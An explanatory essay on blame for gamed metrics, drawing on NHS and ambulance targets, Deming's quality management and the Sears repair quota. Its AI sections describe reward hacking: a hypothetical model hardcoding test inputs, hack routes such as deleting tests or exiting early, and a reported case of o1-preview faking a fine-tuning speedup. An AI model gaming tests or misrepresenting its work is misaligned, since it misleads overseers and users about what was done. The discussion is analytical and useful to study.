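# Who is to blame for a gamed metric: the people who set the incentive or those who exploit it

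## What it means to game a metric and to be at fault for it

Gaming a metric means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. People have gamed metrics tied to rewards or penalties in Soviet factories and English hospitals, and over the past decade AI developers have seen their models do something similar in training. These cases tend to cause disagreement about who is at fault. Some people blame the incentive designer, meaning whoever chose the target, the measure, and the rewards or penalties. Others blame whoever exploited the incentive.

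Two invented cases show the pattern. In the first, a software company pays its customer-support team by the number of tickets closed. Each ticket records one customer's problem and can be closed with one click, so workers soon start closing tickets without solving the problems. Within a quarter, they close twice as many tickets as before, while customers keep writing in about the same faults.

In the second, an AI developer trains a model to write code. An automatic checker runs tests on each program, and the model's reward depends on how many tests pass. One exercise is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the examples given are the three lists that the checker will use. The model writes a program that looks for those three lists and prints the right answer for each. The program passes every test but can't sort any other list.

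### Gaming, honest failure and misdirected effort

A bad result alone does not show that someone gamed a metric. A support worker who tries to repair a customer's fault, cannot, and leaves the ticket open has failed honestly, as has one who closes the ticket sincerely believing the repair worked. A worker who spends a week on a long guide to a feature no customer uses has misdirected their effort but exploited nothing. Similarly, a sorting program that breaks on very long lists has a bug, and one that sorts from high to low because the model misread the instructions solves the wrong problem. Only a program written to handle just the three test lists earns its score by a route that leaves the task undone.

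Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English National Health Service (NHS), define gaming as "reactive subversion", or "hitting the target and missing the point". The word "reactive" ties the conduct to the target. They sort the people who work under targets into four groups by motive, and only the last two game. "Saints" report their own shortcomings. "Honest triers" do not advertise their failures but do not fiddle the figures either. The Bristol Royal Infirmary, for example, made no attempt in the 1990s to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the goals of the people who set the targets, but game the targets when they have reason and opportunity. When England set a target that family doctors see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies stopped booking any appointment more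 than 48 hours ahead. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals altogether and manipulate data to hide what they do.

Their definition is somewhat wider than the one used here. It includes neglecting whatever the target leaves out, and their list of gaming problems in the Soviet system includes the factory director who held down output, and so lowered the score, to keep next year's target low. A support worker who picks out the easy tickets, solves them properly and lets the hard ones wait is a borderline case, because the purpose suffers but is not wholly defeated.

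These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. Bevan and Hood point out that when a target is reported as met, there are four possibilities: all is well; the measured work is fine but the unmeasured work has become unacceptably poor; the numbers are accurate but the conduct behind them defeats the goal; or somebody has manipulated the data to hide a miss. A manager who does not know what kind of people work under the target cannot tell which of the four has occurred.

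Gaming is sometimes visible in the data. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an English target under which ambulances had to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes. When inspectors plotted the recorded response times, accurate records should have shown a ragged decline with no jump at eight minutes, but in some services the counts dropped sharply just after that mark or spiked right on it. Staff had "corrected" slower times to fall under the limit, and a reanalysis found such corrections in around a third of the services. One service had a spike at every minute for an innocent reason, as staff had entered many of the times by hand, to the nearest minute. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had improved a service's reported performance by at most 6%, compared with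 gains of up to 20% since 1999, so real improvement occurred alongside the gaming.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it to control the people whose conduct produces it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Bevan and Hood connect the law with the British government's failure to control inflation through money-supply targets in the 1980s, but the Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, identifies a paper that Goodhart gave in Sydney in July 1975 as the first reference to it. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of academic articles. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording, that a measure stops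 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The ambulance target shows how the breakdown happens. Bevan and Hamblin cite an analysis of cardiac arrests in Scotland in the 1990s. Of the patients whom ambulance crews saw within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital, and the analysts estimated that 8% to 10% would have survived had crews arrived in eight or five minutes. The government claimed that hitting the eight-minute target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year. Such estimates assume that ambulances recorded as arriving in eight minutes did so. Once managers' jobs depended on the recorded times, some staff altered them, and an improvement in the figures no longer implied as many extra survivors.

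The law predicts that the number will become unreliable whether the workforce is cynical or the target-setter is careless, so it does not settle who is at fault.

### Three questions about fault

"Whose fault is it?" runs together three questions: who caused the outcome, who deserves blame for it, and who should now change what.

Even in everyday speech, causing something is different from deserving blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is "responsible" for a car breaking down, meaning only that it caused the breakdown. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but it is doubtful that he is to blame. The question of who should change what looks forward, to the duties that come with a role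 or position, such as a doctor's duty to prescribe the right drug and the patient's duty to take it correctly.

In the ticket case, the manager and the workers jointly caused the false closures, because most of them would not have happened without both the manager's pay rule and the workers' clicks. Blame depends on further facts, chiefly what each person knew and what else each could have done. It matters whether the manager had no reason to foresee the clicking or had received a written warning from the workers, and whether a worker knew better or was a new recruit whose trainer had told her that "closed" means "answered once". If the manager had threatened to dismiss anybody who fell below a quota, that might partly excuse the workers, though how far is in dispute.

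Suppose the manager resigns and a successor takes over the pay rule. The successor did not cause last quarter's false closures and deserves no blame for them, but has the authority to change the rule and therefore the duty to change it. If the best repair is a small software change that reopens a ticket when the customer replies, the work goes to an engineer who had no part in the false closures.

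An answer to one question therefore leaves the others open. Someone might blame the workers entirely and still think a new pay rule is the cheapest remedy, or excuse them entirely and still want to retrain them. The quality-management writer W. Edwards Deming traced most failures at work to the system that managers run. That is a claim about causes, and it clearly suggests fixing the system, but deciding who is to blame takes further argument.

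Some philosophers would resist the split between blame and repair because they see assigning blame as already a kind of repair. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is only to ask whom to punish or reward so that the punishment or reward has its effect, and J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. R. Jay Wallace objects that blame looks back at the particular person who did wrong, whereas a concern with good results takes in anybody whom the response might influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in exceptional cases a view like Schlick's may justify treating a person known to be innocent as blameworthy. If docking one scrupulous support worker's pay would frighten the rest into honesty, a purely forward-looking account has trouble explaining why doing so is wrong. Most people feel that it is wrong, which is a reason to keep the questions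 of blame and repair separate.

In the coding case, one of the parties, the trained model, may not be open to blame at all. Being a cause takes no special abilities, but moral responsibility, on the usual account, requires certain powers and capacities. Normal adults may have them, and very young children and animals generally do not. Whether any trained model has them is a separate question, and researchers can study why models cheat without answering it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) borrows theories from criminology to predict when models cheat, but states explicitly that it does not claim that machines are offenders.

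### How reinforcement learning works

The coding model learned by reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In each round of training, the model attempts a task, and its attempts at the same task vary because its output is partly random. A grader, which may be a set of tests, a human judge, or a second model trained to imitate human judges, then gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely.

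Training can discourage honest attempts that fail. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a study of how to detect hacks, trained its models with RLOO, which compares the reward of each attempt with the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries the sorting exercise four times. Three attempts try to sort but contain a bug, so they earn 0. The fourth merely prints the expected answers and earns 1. The others' average is 0 for the fourth attempt, so it gets a push of 1 − 0 = +1. For each honest attempt the others' average is 1/3, so it gets a push of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. This makes the trick more likely and honest sorting less likely, even though the model was perhaps one bug away from sorting correctly. If one honest attempt had also passed, it and the trick would each have received a push of +2/3. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, training reinforces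 whatever satisfies the reward, whether it is a hack or a real solution.

The training objective is everything that decides which behaviour training reinforces: the reward, the grader, the tasks and the environment in which the model works. It puts into practice the specification, which is the written or coded statement of what the system should do. *Coding or Cheating?* describes how developers commonly build a training objective for software repair. They take a past bug report and its fix from a public code project, restore the project to its state before the fix, and give the model the bug report and the old code to work on. Hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, then determine the reward. Passing these tests approximates the real goal, a correct repair.

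A model can exploit gaps in the approximation by altering or deleting tests, writing code for particular test inputs, or making the program quit early with a signal that means success. It can also look for the answer. Developers usually copy the whole project before reverting it to an earlier version, so the copy may still contain the later fix. *Coding or Cheating?* studies models that try to recover this fix instead of reasoning about the code.

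### Reward hacking and its two senses

Reward hacking, the AI form of gaming a metric, means getting high reward in training or in a test in a way the designers did not intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes it to the fact that training optimizes the reward the designer implemented, regardless of what the designer had in mind. Its examples include a robot that triggers a sensor without completing the task, and a language model that writes long explanations because its grader associates length with quality. The book also reports a formal definition from 2022 by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can lower the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. By that standard, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

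*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* turns the idea into a practical test. A response counts as a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists and fails once the researchers remove it. In one experiment they left hints to the answers in the prompts of maths problems. The trained model learned to copy the hint and failed when they removed or replaced it, whereas a model that solved the problems would still have passed.

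*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes loopholes that come from flawed rewards, where the scoring rules favour the wrong behaviour, from those that come from loose environments, where the scoring is reasonable but the model finds a glitch or omission that lets it bypass the challenge. Designers can correct a flawed reward by changing what earns points, and a loose environment by fixing bugs or adding rules they had left unstated. The sorting exercise, with its three known lists, is mostly a scoring problem, and the fix left behind in a copied project is an environment problem. The paper concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment together specify the task. Some writers prefer to call reward hacking "specification gaming" because that name places the error in the design.

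The term has a second ambiguity, which bears more directly on fault. The online post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that share the name. The first, misspecified-reward exploitation, happens when training reinforces behaviour that scores well under the reward function although the developers would have preferred it not to. The stock example is a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of racing. Nobody can diagnose this kind without knowing how the model was trained. The second, task gaming, is cheating on a task that somebody has set the model in words, whether or not it is being trained at the time. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run faster without changing what the script did. After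 a few failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to it, so that it looked as if fine-tuning had taken place.

Faulty training rewards and task gaming often occur together. If the training tests reward code that cheats, the model may also cheat on users' tasks. But each can occur alone. A model can learn to flatter because its grader rewarded flattery, which isn't cheating on a task. Researchers have also produced task gaming without a faulty reward, by training a model on documents about reward hacking. Others speculate, with less evidence, that well-designed training can teach a model persistence that turns into cheating when a task is too hard.

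The post recommends using "reward hacking" only for the training phenomenon. Common usage is broader, and the definition above covers both senses, so we have to check where the behaviour came from in each case. A developer who catches a model cheating on a user's task does not yet know whether a bad reward taught it to cheat, and a better reward may not be enough to stop it.

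## The quality-management case for blaming the system

The fullest argument for looking at the system before the worker comes from quality management, the discipline of reducing faults in goods and services. Its best-known figure, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, taught Japanese managers and engineers from 1950 onwards. Deming thought that most trouble at work comes from conditions that workers neither chose nor control, so a manager who scolds them for it blames the wrong people and doesn't fix the problem.

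He developed the argument to explain defects, such as off-centre holes and missing cartons, made by people who were mostly trying to do the job properly. Gaming is a different kind of failure, so the argument has to be extended somewhat to cover it.

### Common causes and special causes

The quality of all work varies. Someone who drills a hundred holes a day will put a few off centre, and the number will differ from day to day. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, a speech he gave in New Delhi, Deming (1971) divided the reasons into special causes and common causes. A special cause affects a particular worker or machine. It often comes and goes, and the worker can usually find and fix it. A common cause affects everyone who does the job and persists until management removes it. Deming's examples include poor light, unsuitable raw materials, bad instruction and machines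 that the setting crew always sets wrong.

A small shoe factory described in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) shows why Deming gave management the job of fixing the system. The sewing-machine operators were losing much of their time to rethreading, and the owner blamed their inexperience and carelessness. But every operator had the same trouble on every machine, which suggested a shared cause, and a few tests showed that it was the thread. The owner had been buying poor thread at bargain prices, and the lost machine time had cost him hundreds of times what he saved. The operators could not have solved the problem by working harder, or even by finding the cause, because they did not buy the thread.

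Deming allowed for an exception to the claim that only management can change the system. In Japan, groups of four to eight workers, called quality control (QC) circles, studied and revised their own part of the production system. He described this as a partial decentralization of management's responsibility, so managers still had to give workers the authority first.

Deming told the two kinds of cause apart with the control chart, a graph invented by the American statistician Walter Shewhart. The chart plots a result, such as the number of defects per day, with a centre line at the average. Upper and lower control limits, usually three standard deviations from the centre, show how far results would stray from the average by chance alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely results typically scatter around their average.) A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a special cause,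 but variation between them gives no reason to single anybody out. The limits are calculated from the results themselves, so they show what the process can do, which may be far from what management wants.

Once workers have removed the special causes, the process is stable and fails at a predictable rate. Deming's 1971 speech included a chart of 20 operators doing essentially the same job. Their defect rates varied around 2%, and none stood out. He concluded that the operators had given all they had to offer, and that management could either reduce the common causes or accept a 2% defect rate.

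Deming's *Report to Management*, published in *Quality Progress* in 1972, contains extracts from his advice to a large company and applies the same reasoning to responsibility. The company had put up a slogan everywhere, and Deming wondered how anyone could live up to it when workers had no way of knowing what their job was or how to do it better. He wanted the company to hold a worker "responsible for what he himself can govern, and not for the sins of management". The worker would still have a duty to keep his own work in statistical control and act on the signals.

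### Why confusing the two makes results worse

Suppose a drill hits the target on average, and chance scatters the holes with a standard deviation of 1 mm. A foreman complains about every miss, so after each hole the worker shifts the aim by the size of the miss in the opposite direction. If one hole lands 2 mm too far right, the worker moves the aim 2 mm left, and the next hole, which would have been perfect, lands 2 mm too far left. Each hole's error is now its own random error minus the previous hole's random error. The worker's conscientious response to the complaints therefore doubles the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which raises the standard deviation from 1 mm to 1.41 mm.

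Deming's followers call this tampering, and a University of Alberta teaching page on his book *Out of the Crisis* gives the general rule that tampering with a stable process increases its variation. If the drill had slipped out of position, correcting the aim would have helped. A worker can err by adjusting when nothing has changed or by failing to adjust when something has, and only the chart gives them a sensible basis for deciding whether to adjust.

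Managers can make the same mistakes with people. In his 1975 paper Deming examined a freight company where 150 drivers had made 617 recorded mistakes in a year, such as signing for ten cartons and picking up nine. After each mistake the company sent the driver the same letter, whether the mistake was the driver's first that year or fifteenth. Deming asked what the records would look like if all the drivers were equally careful and chance alone distributed the mistakes. The average was 617 ÷ 150, or 4.1 per driver, and the upper control limit was 12. The number of drivers with four mistakes or fewer was also far higher than chance would allow, so he split the drivers into three groups.

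| Mistakes in the year | Drivers | Share of all mistakes | What Deming advised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 or more | 7 | 18% | Treat as special causes, but check their routes and mileage before criticising them |
| 5 to 11 | 41 | 51% | Improve the system |
| 0 to 4 | 102 | 31% | Find out how they do it, and have them teach the others |

Deming thought a letter could only demoralize most of the drivers, because it blamed them for faults of the system. He had told the company to check whether the seven outliers had unusually difficult routes or exceptionally high mileage, and the check found an explanation of that kind, which partly excused even them. A point outside the limits is therefore a reason to investigate someone, but it doesn't establish that they are at fault.

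Rewards can go wrong in the same way. On a production line where all 50 workers were in statistical control, a personnel manager proposed a monthly prize and half a day off for the one with the fewest defects. Deming said the plan was a lottery, which he had no objection to as long as management called it one. He thought conscientious losers would look for what they were doing wrong, change their methods needlessly, and end up with more variable work than before.

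### The red bead experiment

Deming turned this argument into a classroom exercise. According to the Deming Institute, which carries on his teaching, he used it from the early 1980s to show, among other things, that ranking people by results the system produces is a fallacy.

James R. Martin, an accounting professor, lists the equipment as a box of 4,000 wooden beads, 800 red and 3,200 white, and a paddle with 50 bead-sized hollows. Six "willing workers" take turns for four days. Each mixes the beads by pouring them into a second box and back, then scoops out 50 with the paddle as that day's output. White beads are good product, and red beads are defects the customer will not accept. The standard is 50 white beads per worker per day. Two inspectors count the red beads independently, and a chief inspector verifies the counts.

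A fifth of the beads are red, so a 50-bead paddle should bring up 50 × 0.2 = 10 red beads on average. The standard deviation is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) = √8, or about 2.83. Three standard deviations are about 8.5, which puts the control limits at 1.5 and 18.5. If only chance is at work, about 997 of every 1,000 counts will fall between those limits.

On a typical day, the best and worst of the six workers differ by about seven red beads, although all six are doing the same thing. Monday's best worker has about a one-in-six chance of being best on Tuesday, the same as everyone else. A manager who promotes the worker with 6 red beads and puts the worker with 14 on probation is treating a difference due to chance as a difference in skill.

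*The Read Beads* [sic] (2011), a blog post, gives the 24 counts from one of Deming's own sessions, which ranged from 5 to 17 and averaged 9.17. When an audience member argued that the average ought to be 10, Deming objected to assuming something one does not know. A paddle samples mechanically and may not pick up red and white beads equally often, so it is safer to take the centre line from the results. An average of 9.17 gives control limits of about 1.0 and 17.4, and all 24 counts fall inside them. Edwards (1998), in *Deming's red bead experiment and mechanical sampling*, worked out the statistics for this kind of sampling and showed that the observed proportion of red beads is an unbiased estimate of the process's defect rate.

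The red bead experiment proves less than its admirers sometimes suggest. Its rules guarantee that skill and effort make no difference, so the rankings can only reflect luck. The Deming Institute's *Lessons From the Red Bead Experiment with Dr. Deming* concedes that the set-up is unrealistic, and defends it as a simplification of the common experience of working in a broken system one cannot change. That is a fair defence, but the experiment cannot show how many real workplaces are like this, so people usually quote a percentage instead.

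### Where the 94% and 85/15 figures come from

The most often quoted figure is 94%, from Deming's *Out of the Crisis*, published in the 1980s. He wrote that "most troubles and most possibilities for improvement" divide into something like 94% that belongs to the system, which is management's responsibility, and 6% that is special. The passage, as reproduced by the Deming Institute, begins "I should estimate that in my experience", so he presented the figure as an estimate, not a survey result.

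An earlier version of the figure is the 85/15 rule. Joiner (1985), in *The Key Role of Statisticians in the Transformation of North American Industry*, credited it to Deming and to Joseph Juran, another American pioneer of quality control, and noted that Deming had since moved up to 94%. A table in Deming's 1975 paper has 85% above a column on faults of the system and 15% above a column on special causes. The table cites Juran's *Quality Control Handbook*, but the citation appears beside advice on tracing individual causes and is to the pages that the handbook lists under "Pareto". Deming based the percentages on his own experience. He said they were only meant to indicate that system problems overshadow special causes, and that they would fluctuate as a company removed causes of either kind.

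The Pareto reference may help explain why 95/5 is often confused with 80/20. Juran (1974), in *The Non Pareto Principle*, recalled how in the late 1940s he came to see "the vital few and trivial many" as a universal principle, in which a small share of causes produces most of an effect, often put as 80/20. The principle describes how unequal causes are, regardless of who controls them. *95/5 explained*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, conflates the two ideas by presenting 95/5 as an updated version of Pareto's 80/20.

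The same page attributes 95% of performance to systems and 5% to people. Joiner, too, described the smaller share as the problems "due to workers". But Deming attributed that share to "special" causes, which can include a faulty machine. The larger share also involves human choices, because it includes management's decisions.

The figure is weak as a measurement. Deming's own freight data do not clearly support it, because he attributed only about half of the drivers' mistakes to the system, and the total reaches 82% only if the careful drivers' mistakes are added. The figure is also high partly because he counted anything a whole workforce shares as part of the system, including "mild but uniform carelessness". If everyone in a workplace is equally careless, 100% of the mistakes are attributed to the system. And when two causes are each necessary, there is no single correct way to divide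 the result between them. In the ticket example, most false closures needed both the pay rule and the clicks, so nearly the whole effect could be attributed to either.

There is little evidence to set against these doubts. In a literature review for a doctoral thesis, Polito (2002) found very little rigorous empirical research on Deming's philosophy and a good deal of anecdote. The number is taught anyway, and a current textbook by Barlow and Schvaneveldt expects students to explain why 80–85% of quality problems originate in systems and processes. An estimate from an observer with decades of experience in many industries is a good reason to inspect the system first, but it doesn't establish what share of the blame for a particular scandal belongs to the managers.

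### When the failure is deliberate

The main objection to applying this argument to gaming is that the bead workers are honest. They want white beads and cannot get them, whereas a support worker who closes an unsolved ticket could have left it open.

Deming's bead experiment can help test the objection if the workers count and record their own red beads, much as support workers close their own tickets. In Deming's version, inspectors do the counting, which leaves the workers little room to cheat.

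If one worker reports zero red beads while the other five are honest, the report falls below the lower control limit of 1.5. The probability that an honest worker draws 50 white beads is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. Deming's method correctly flags the report as the result of a special cause, so that worker is the one to investigate.

A more cautious cheat who hides half of the red beads will report about 5 a day, which is well inside the limits, so no single day's count will reveal the cheating. The four-day total usually would, because an honest total averages 40, with limits at about 23 and 57, and the cheat's total averages 20.

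If all six workers hide half their red beads, the centre line, which is calculated from the reports, falls to 5. The upper limit is about 11.4, and there is no lower limit because it would be below zero. Nobody stands out, and the chart looks like that of a stable process with 10% defects. If the workers toss a coin for each red bead to decide whether to hide it, their reports will follow the same pattern as honest reports from a box with half as many red beads, and no analysis of the reports alone could tell the two apart. If they halve their counts instead, the numbers will vary less than chance would predict, and a careful statistician might notice. A manager with honest earlier records would see a sudden drop from 10 to 5 but might well take it for an improvement, especially if a new target had arrived the same week, while customers would know otherwise because they kept finding red beads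 in their deliveries.

A control chart sorts causes by how widely workers share them and contains no information about intent. By Deming's rule, a fraud is the worker's responsibility if one worker commits it and the system's if the whole workforce does. This rule is a sensible guide to repair, because replacing one cheat in a workforce of cheats changes little. But it is an odd way to assign blame, since each worker has told the same lie in both cases. If everyone lies, that is some evidence that the pressure is severe, but a workforce can also develop a shared habit that nobody forced on it.

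Deming had already extended his argument beyond careful workers. In 1975 he wrote that calling attention to one careless act in a climate of general carelessness was a waste of time, because the general condition was the fault of management, not of any one worker or even all of them. A case in his 1971 speech also seems to answer the objection that the worker could have done otherwise. A skilled worker printed figures on dials for an entire production line, and her defects were expensive. The plant manager insisted that she knew her job and that every spoiled dial could have been a good one, and Deming agreed completely. But her weekly defects were in statistical control, so although she could get any given dial right, she could not lower her overall defect rate without learning the job afresh.

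The dial printer could not have ended her errors by deciding to, but a support worker who decides to stop closing unsolved tickets will stop producing false closures that day. A defender of the support workers therefore cannot argue that each false closure is avoidable but the rate is not. The obstacle is the consequences a worker would face for stopping, so any excuse has to rest on those consequences. Deming's views on targets are relevant to that argument.

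### Quotas, numerical goals and fear

Three of Deming's 14 points for managers bear directly on gaming. In *Deming's 14 points*, from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, point 8 is to drive out fear, point 10 is to eliminate slogans and targets that ask the workforce for zero defects, and point 11 is to eliminate quotas on the factory floor and management by numerical goals. Deming's reason for point 10, as with the beads, is that most causes of low quality lie beyond the workers' power, so demanding more from them only creates adversarial relationships.

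In his last book, *The New Economics*, Deming wrote that a numerical goal "leads to distortion and faking", especially when the system cannot meet it. In the same passage, which the Deming Institute reproduces, he wrote that anybody will meet the quota they are given, and that the worker "is not responsible for the losses so generated".

The bead game already contains such a quota. The standard of 50 white beads a day means zero red beads, which an honest worker will manage about once in 70,000 days. A report of zero red beads exposed the lone cheat, yet management demands that same report from everyone. Easier quotas produce less pressure. An honest worker can meet a limit of 10 red beads on about 58% of days, and a limit of 5 on about one day in 20. For this reason, Deming insisted in a 1971 speech that a goal must lie within the capability of the process, and he regarded goals beyond it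 as a great mistake made by managers around the world.

Fear can also lead people to report dishonest figures. Hunter, in *Where There is Fear You Do Not Get Honest Figures*, quotes Deming's explanation that people who bring bad news fare badly, so anyone may bring the boss only good news to keep their job. Hunter adds that promotions, bonuses and vague definitions of what to count can also taint data, and that blaming people for bad results increases fear and makes the next figures less honest. Joiner observed that managers know a group will generally deliver if pressed hard enough, so they conclude that pressure works and don't see how it distorts the rest of the system.

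Critics have questioned Deming's advice more than his diagnosis. Baudin (2012), who writes about manufacturing, points out that security is hard to create and easy to destroy, and that Deming doesn't explain how to provide it. Baudin also finds that management by fear has had mixed results, although his Soviet example fits the prediction that fear leads to padded figures. Abolishing all numerical goals is also a drastic remedy, given that response times really improved under the English ambulance target.

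The results under that target also count against the claim that anybody will fake, since most of the ambulance services showed no sign of "corrected" times. Some may have met the target honestly or cheated without leaving a trace, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them. Bevan and Hood's "honest triers" are also counterexamples. Experiments on goals and cheating, and the fake accounts that staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened under sales quotas, test the claim more directly than beads do.

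A weaker version of Deming's claim is easier to defend. Targets that the system cannot meet, backed by the threat of dismissal, will make some people cheat who otherwise would not, and management can predict this without knowing who they will be. That is enough to make management a cause of the cheating and responsible for changing the target. Whether it also clears the worker of blame depends on what would have happened to the worker for reporting honestly. A worker who would lose the job for reporting 10 red beads has a serious excuse, much stronger than that of a worker who would only miss a bonus. Deming's 1972 rule, that a worker answers for what he himself can govern, does not settle the matter in the worker's favour, because a worker who cannot govern how many red beads come up on the paddle can still govern the number he writes down.

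## The case for holding people responsible under pressure

The argument for holding workers responsible when they game a target is that they chose to do it, and are to blame unless the pressure was severe enough to excuse them. The car-repair centres that the American retailer Sears ran in the early 1990s are a good test of this argument, because the cost fell on customers who had no part in setting the target.

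### The Sears repair quota

Sears's service advisers told customers what their cars needed and sold them the work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears Offered Prizes, Trips*, California officials said Sears had slashed hourly wages, begun paying commissions and set strict sales quotas. Chester Swart, a 14-year veteran of one store, said he was told to sell $147 of parts and service an hour.

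In 1992 California's Department of Consumer Affairs moved to revoke Sears's repair licence. Its undercover agents had brought in cars for repair, most of which had worn brake pads but no other mechanical fault. The Los Angeles Times' *State to Seek to Lift Auto Repair License of Sears* (1992) reports that Sears overcharged them in 35 of 38 tests, by $223 on average, and once replaced springs that had been driven only 18 miles.

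Sears denied fraud. In the Los Angeles Times' *New State Probe of Sears Could Lead to Suit* (1992), the company's lawyer said that investigators had tricked staff into thinking repairs were necessary by using older cars with signs of wear and even aging some brake parts with acid. He called the sales goals "modest" and "easy to attain", though he could not cite an example. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sears Troubles Go Beyond Auto Scandal* reports that regulators in New York and Illinois said they had found no wrongdoing.

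Suppose the cars one adviser sees under this quota actually need $100 of work an hour (an invented figure). He is $47 an hour short, or $376 over an eight-hour shift. Two unneeded repairs a day, at the $223 the state found, would more than close the gap, so each day he tells two customers with sound springs that they need new ones.

Sears's chairman, Edward Brennan, conceded that the goal-setting process for advisers had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". *Goals Gone Wild*, a critique of goal-setting by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, takes this as an admission that the goals had motivated employees to deceive customers. But Brennan admitted only that the goals had helped cause "mistakes", which leaves open whether anybody did wrong.

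Lynn Sharp Paine, a professor at Harvard Business School, argues in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994) that Sears's managers had not set out to defraud anyone. Facing falling revenue, they gave advisers quotas for particular parts and paid them on commission, which left some with few legitimate ways to reach their goals. The managers also never made clear where preventive maintenance ended and unnecessary service began, and they had little in place to catch bad practice. Paine thinks it unsurprising that some employees exaggerated or misled customers. But she holds that managers who fail in this way share responsibility with the people who carry out the misconduct, so in her account the advisers are still partly to blame.

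### The argument against the adviser

The case for blaming the adviser is that he knew the customer did not need the springs, he could have refused to sell them or reported the practice, and the sale harmed someone who trusted his advice.

Real advisers differ most in what they know. Someone whose managers taught him that springs wear out at a certain mileage may sell them in good faith, and scratches under a station wagon may fool an honest inspector. Others knew better, including an adviser in Orange County who told the newspaper that he sold people things to meet the day's quota and that "it wasn't right". The adviser in the example has looked at the springs and seen that they are sound, so he cannot plead ignorance.

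He also had other options, but they were difficult or risky. The Orange County adviser asked for a transfer and eventually got one. *Former Sears Mechanic Files Suit* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) describes a lawsuit by Roger Sult, who had worked for Sears for 16 years. Sult alleged that his supervisors repeatedly disciplined him for refusing to sell unnecessary repairs, then told him to resign with a severance package or be fired. Sears would not comment on his specific claims. If they are true, an adviser could refuse, but he could lose his job for it. He could also report the practice, since state officials said they had evidence from informants inside Sears.

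The adviser's conduct is worse than some other kinds of gaming because it harms the customer. If a worker pads a figure that only his boss reads, he deceives the person who set the target. The adviser's customer set no target and could not easily check the advice. The pressure on the adviser explains why he wanted the sale, but it doesn't justify harming the customer to get it.

The adviser's job has to be weighed against all the sales he makes to keep it. At two sales a day over 250 working days, he takes 500 × $223 = $111,500 a year from customers, several times what an average American worker then earned, and the total grows for as long as he keeps the job. A defender might answer that he chose the lesser evil because losing a job is a much greater harm than losing $223, but that comparison works only for a single sale.

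### Whether the threat of losing a job is duress

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish three kinds of defence. A justification shows that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. An excuse shows that the person does not deserve blame for a wrong act. Mitigation reduces the blame without removing it. Duress, meaning pressure severe enough to excuse or partly excuse a wrong act, is usually classed as an excuse.

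Aristotle discussed such pressure in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A ship's captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm does something nobody would choose in calm weather, but he chooses it to save the ship. Aristotle called such actions "mixed" and thought them closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the person could have held back. He thought people sometimes pardon wrongs done under a strain that no human being could bear, but that some acts are so bad that one should die rather than do them. The adviser's sales are mixed in this sense, although he sacrifices other people's money, and many people bear the loss of a job.

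Criminal law sets a high bar for excusing people who act under threat. In England, the defence of duress requires a threat of death or serious injury. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. A threat of dismissal is neither, so the adviser has no defence of duress to a charge of fraud. Contract law does recognise "economic duress", but it lets the victim escape a bargain with the person who applied the pressure, and gives him no right to take money from a stranger.

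The law may be too strict to settle the moral question, since it has to discourage false claims of pressure. In his 1973 essay *Coercion and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt argued that a threat removes a person's responsibility only when his desire to avoid the penalty is so strong that he cannot help acting on it. By that standard, an adviser who panics at the thought of dismissal might be excused for what he sells on a bad afternoon, but not one who calmly sells two sets of springs a day for a year.

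Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives the adviser a better chance of being excused. Wertheimer asks whether the person making the threat had a right to make it and whether the victim had any reasonable alternative to giving in. An employer may normally dismiss an employee for weak sales, but has no right to dismiss him for refusing to cheat customers. If Sult's allegations are true, his supervisors made a wrongful threat. Whether an adviser had a reasonable alternative would depend on his savings, his family and the local job market, and in 1992 the United States was only just emerging from a recession.

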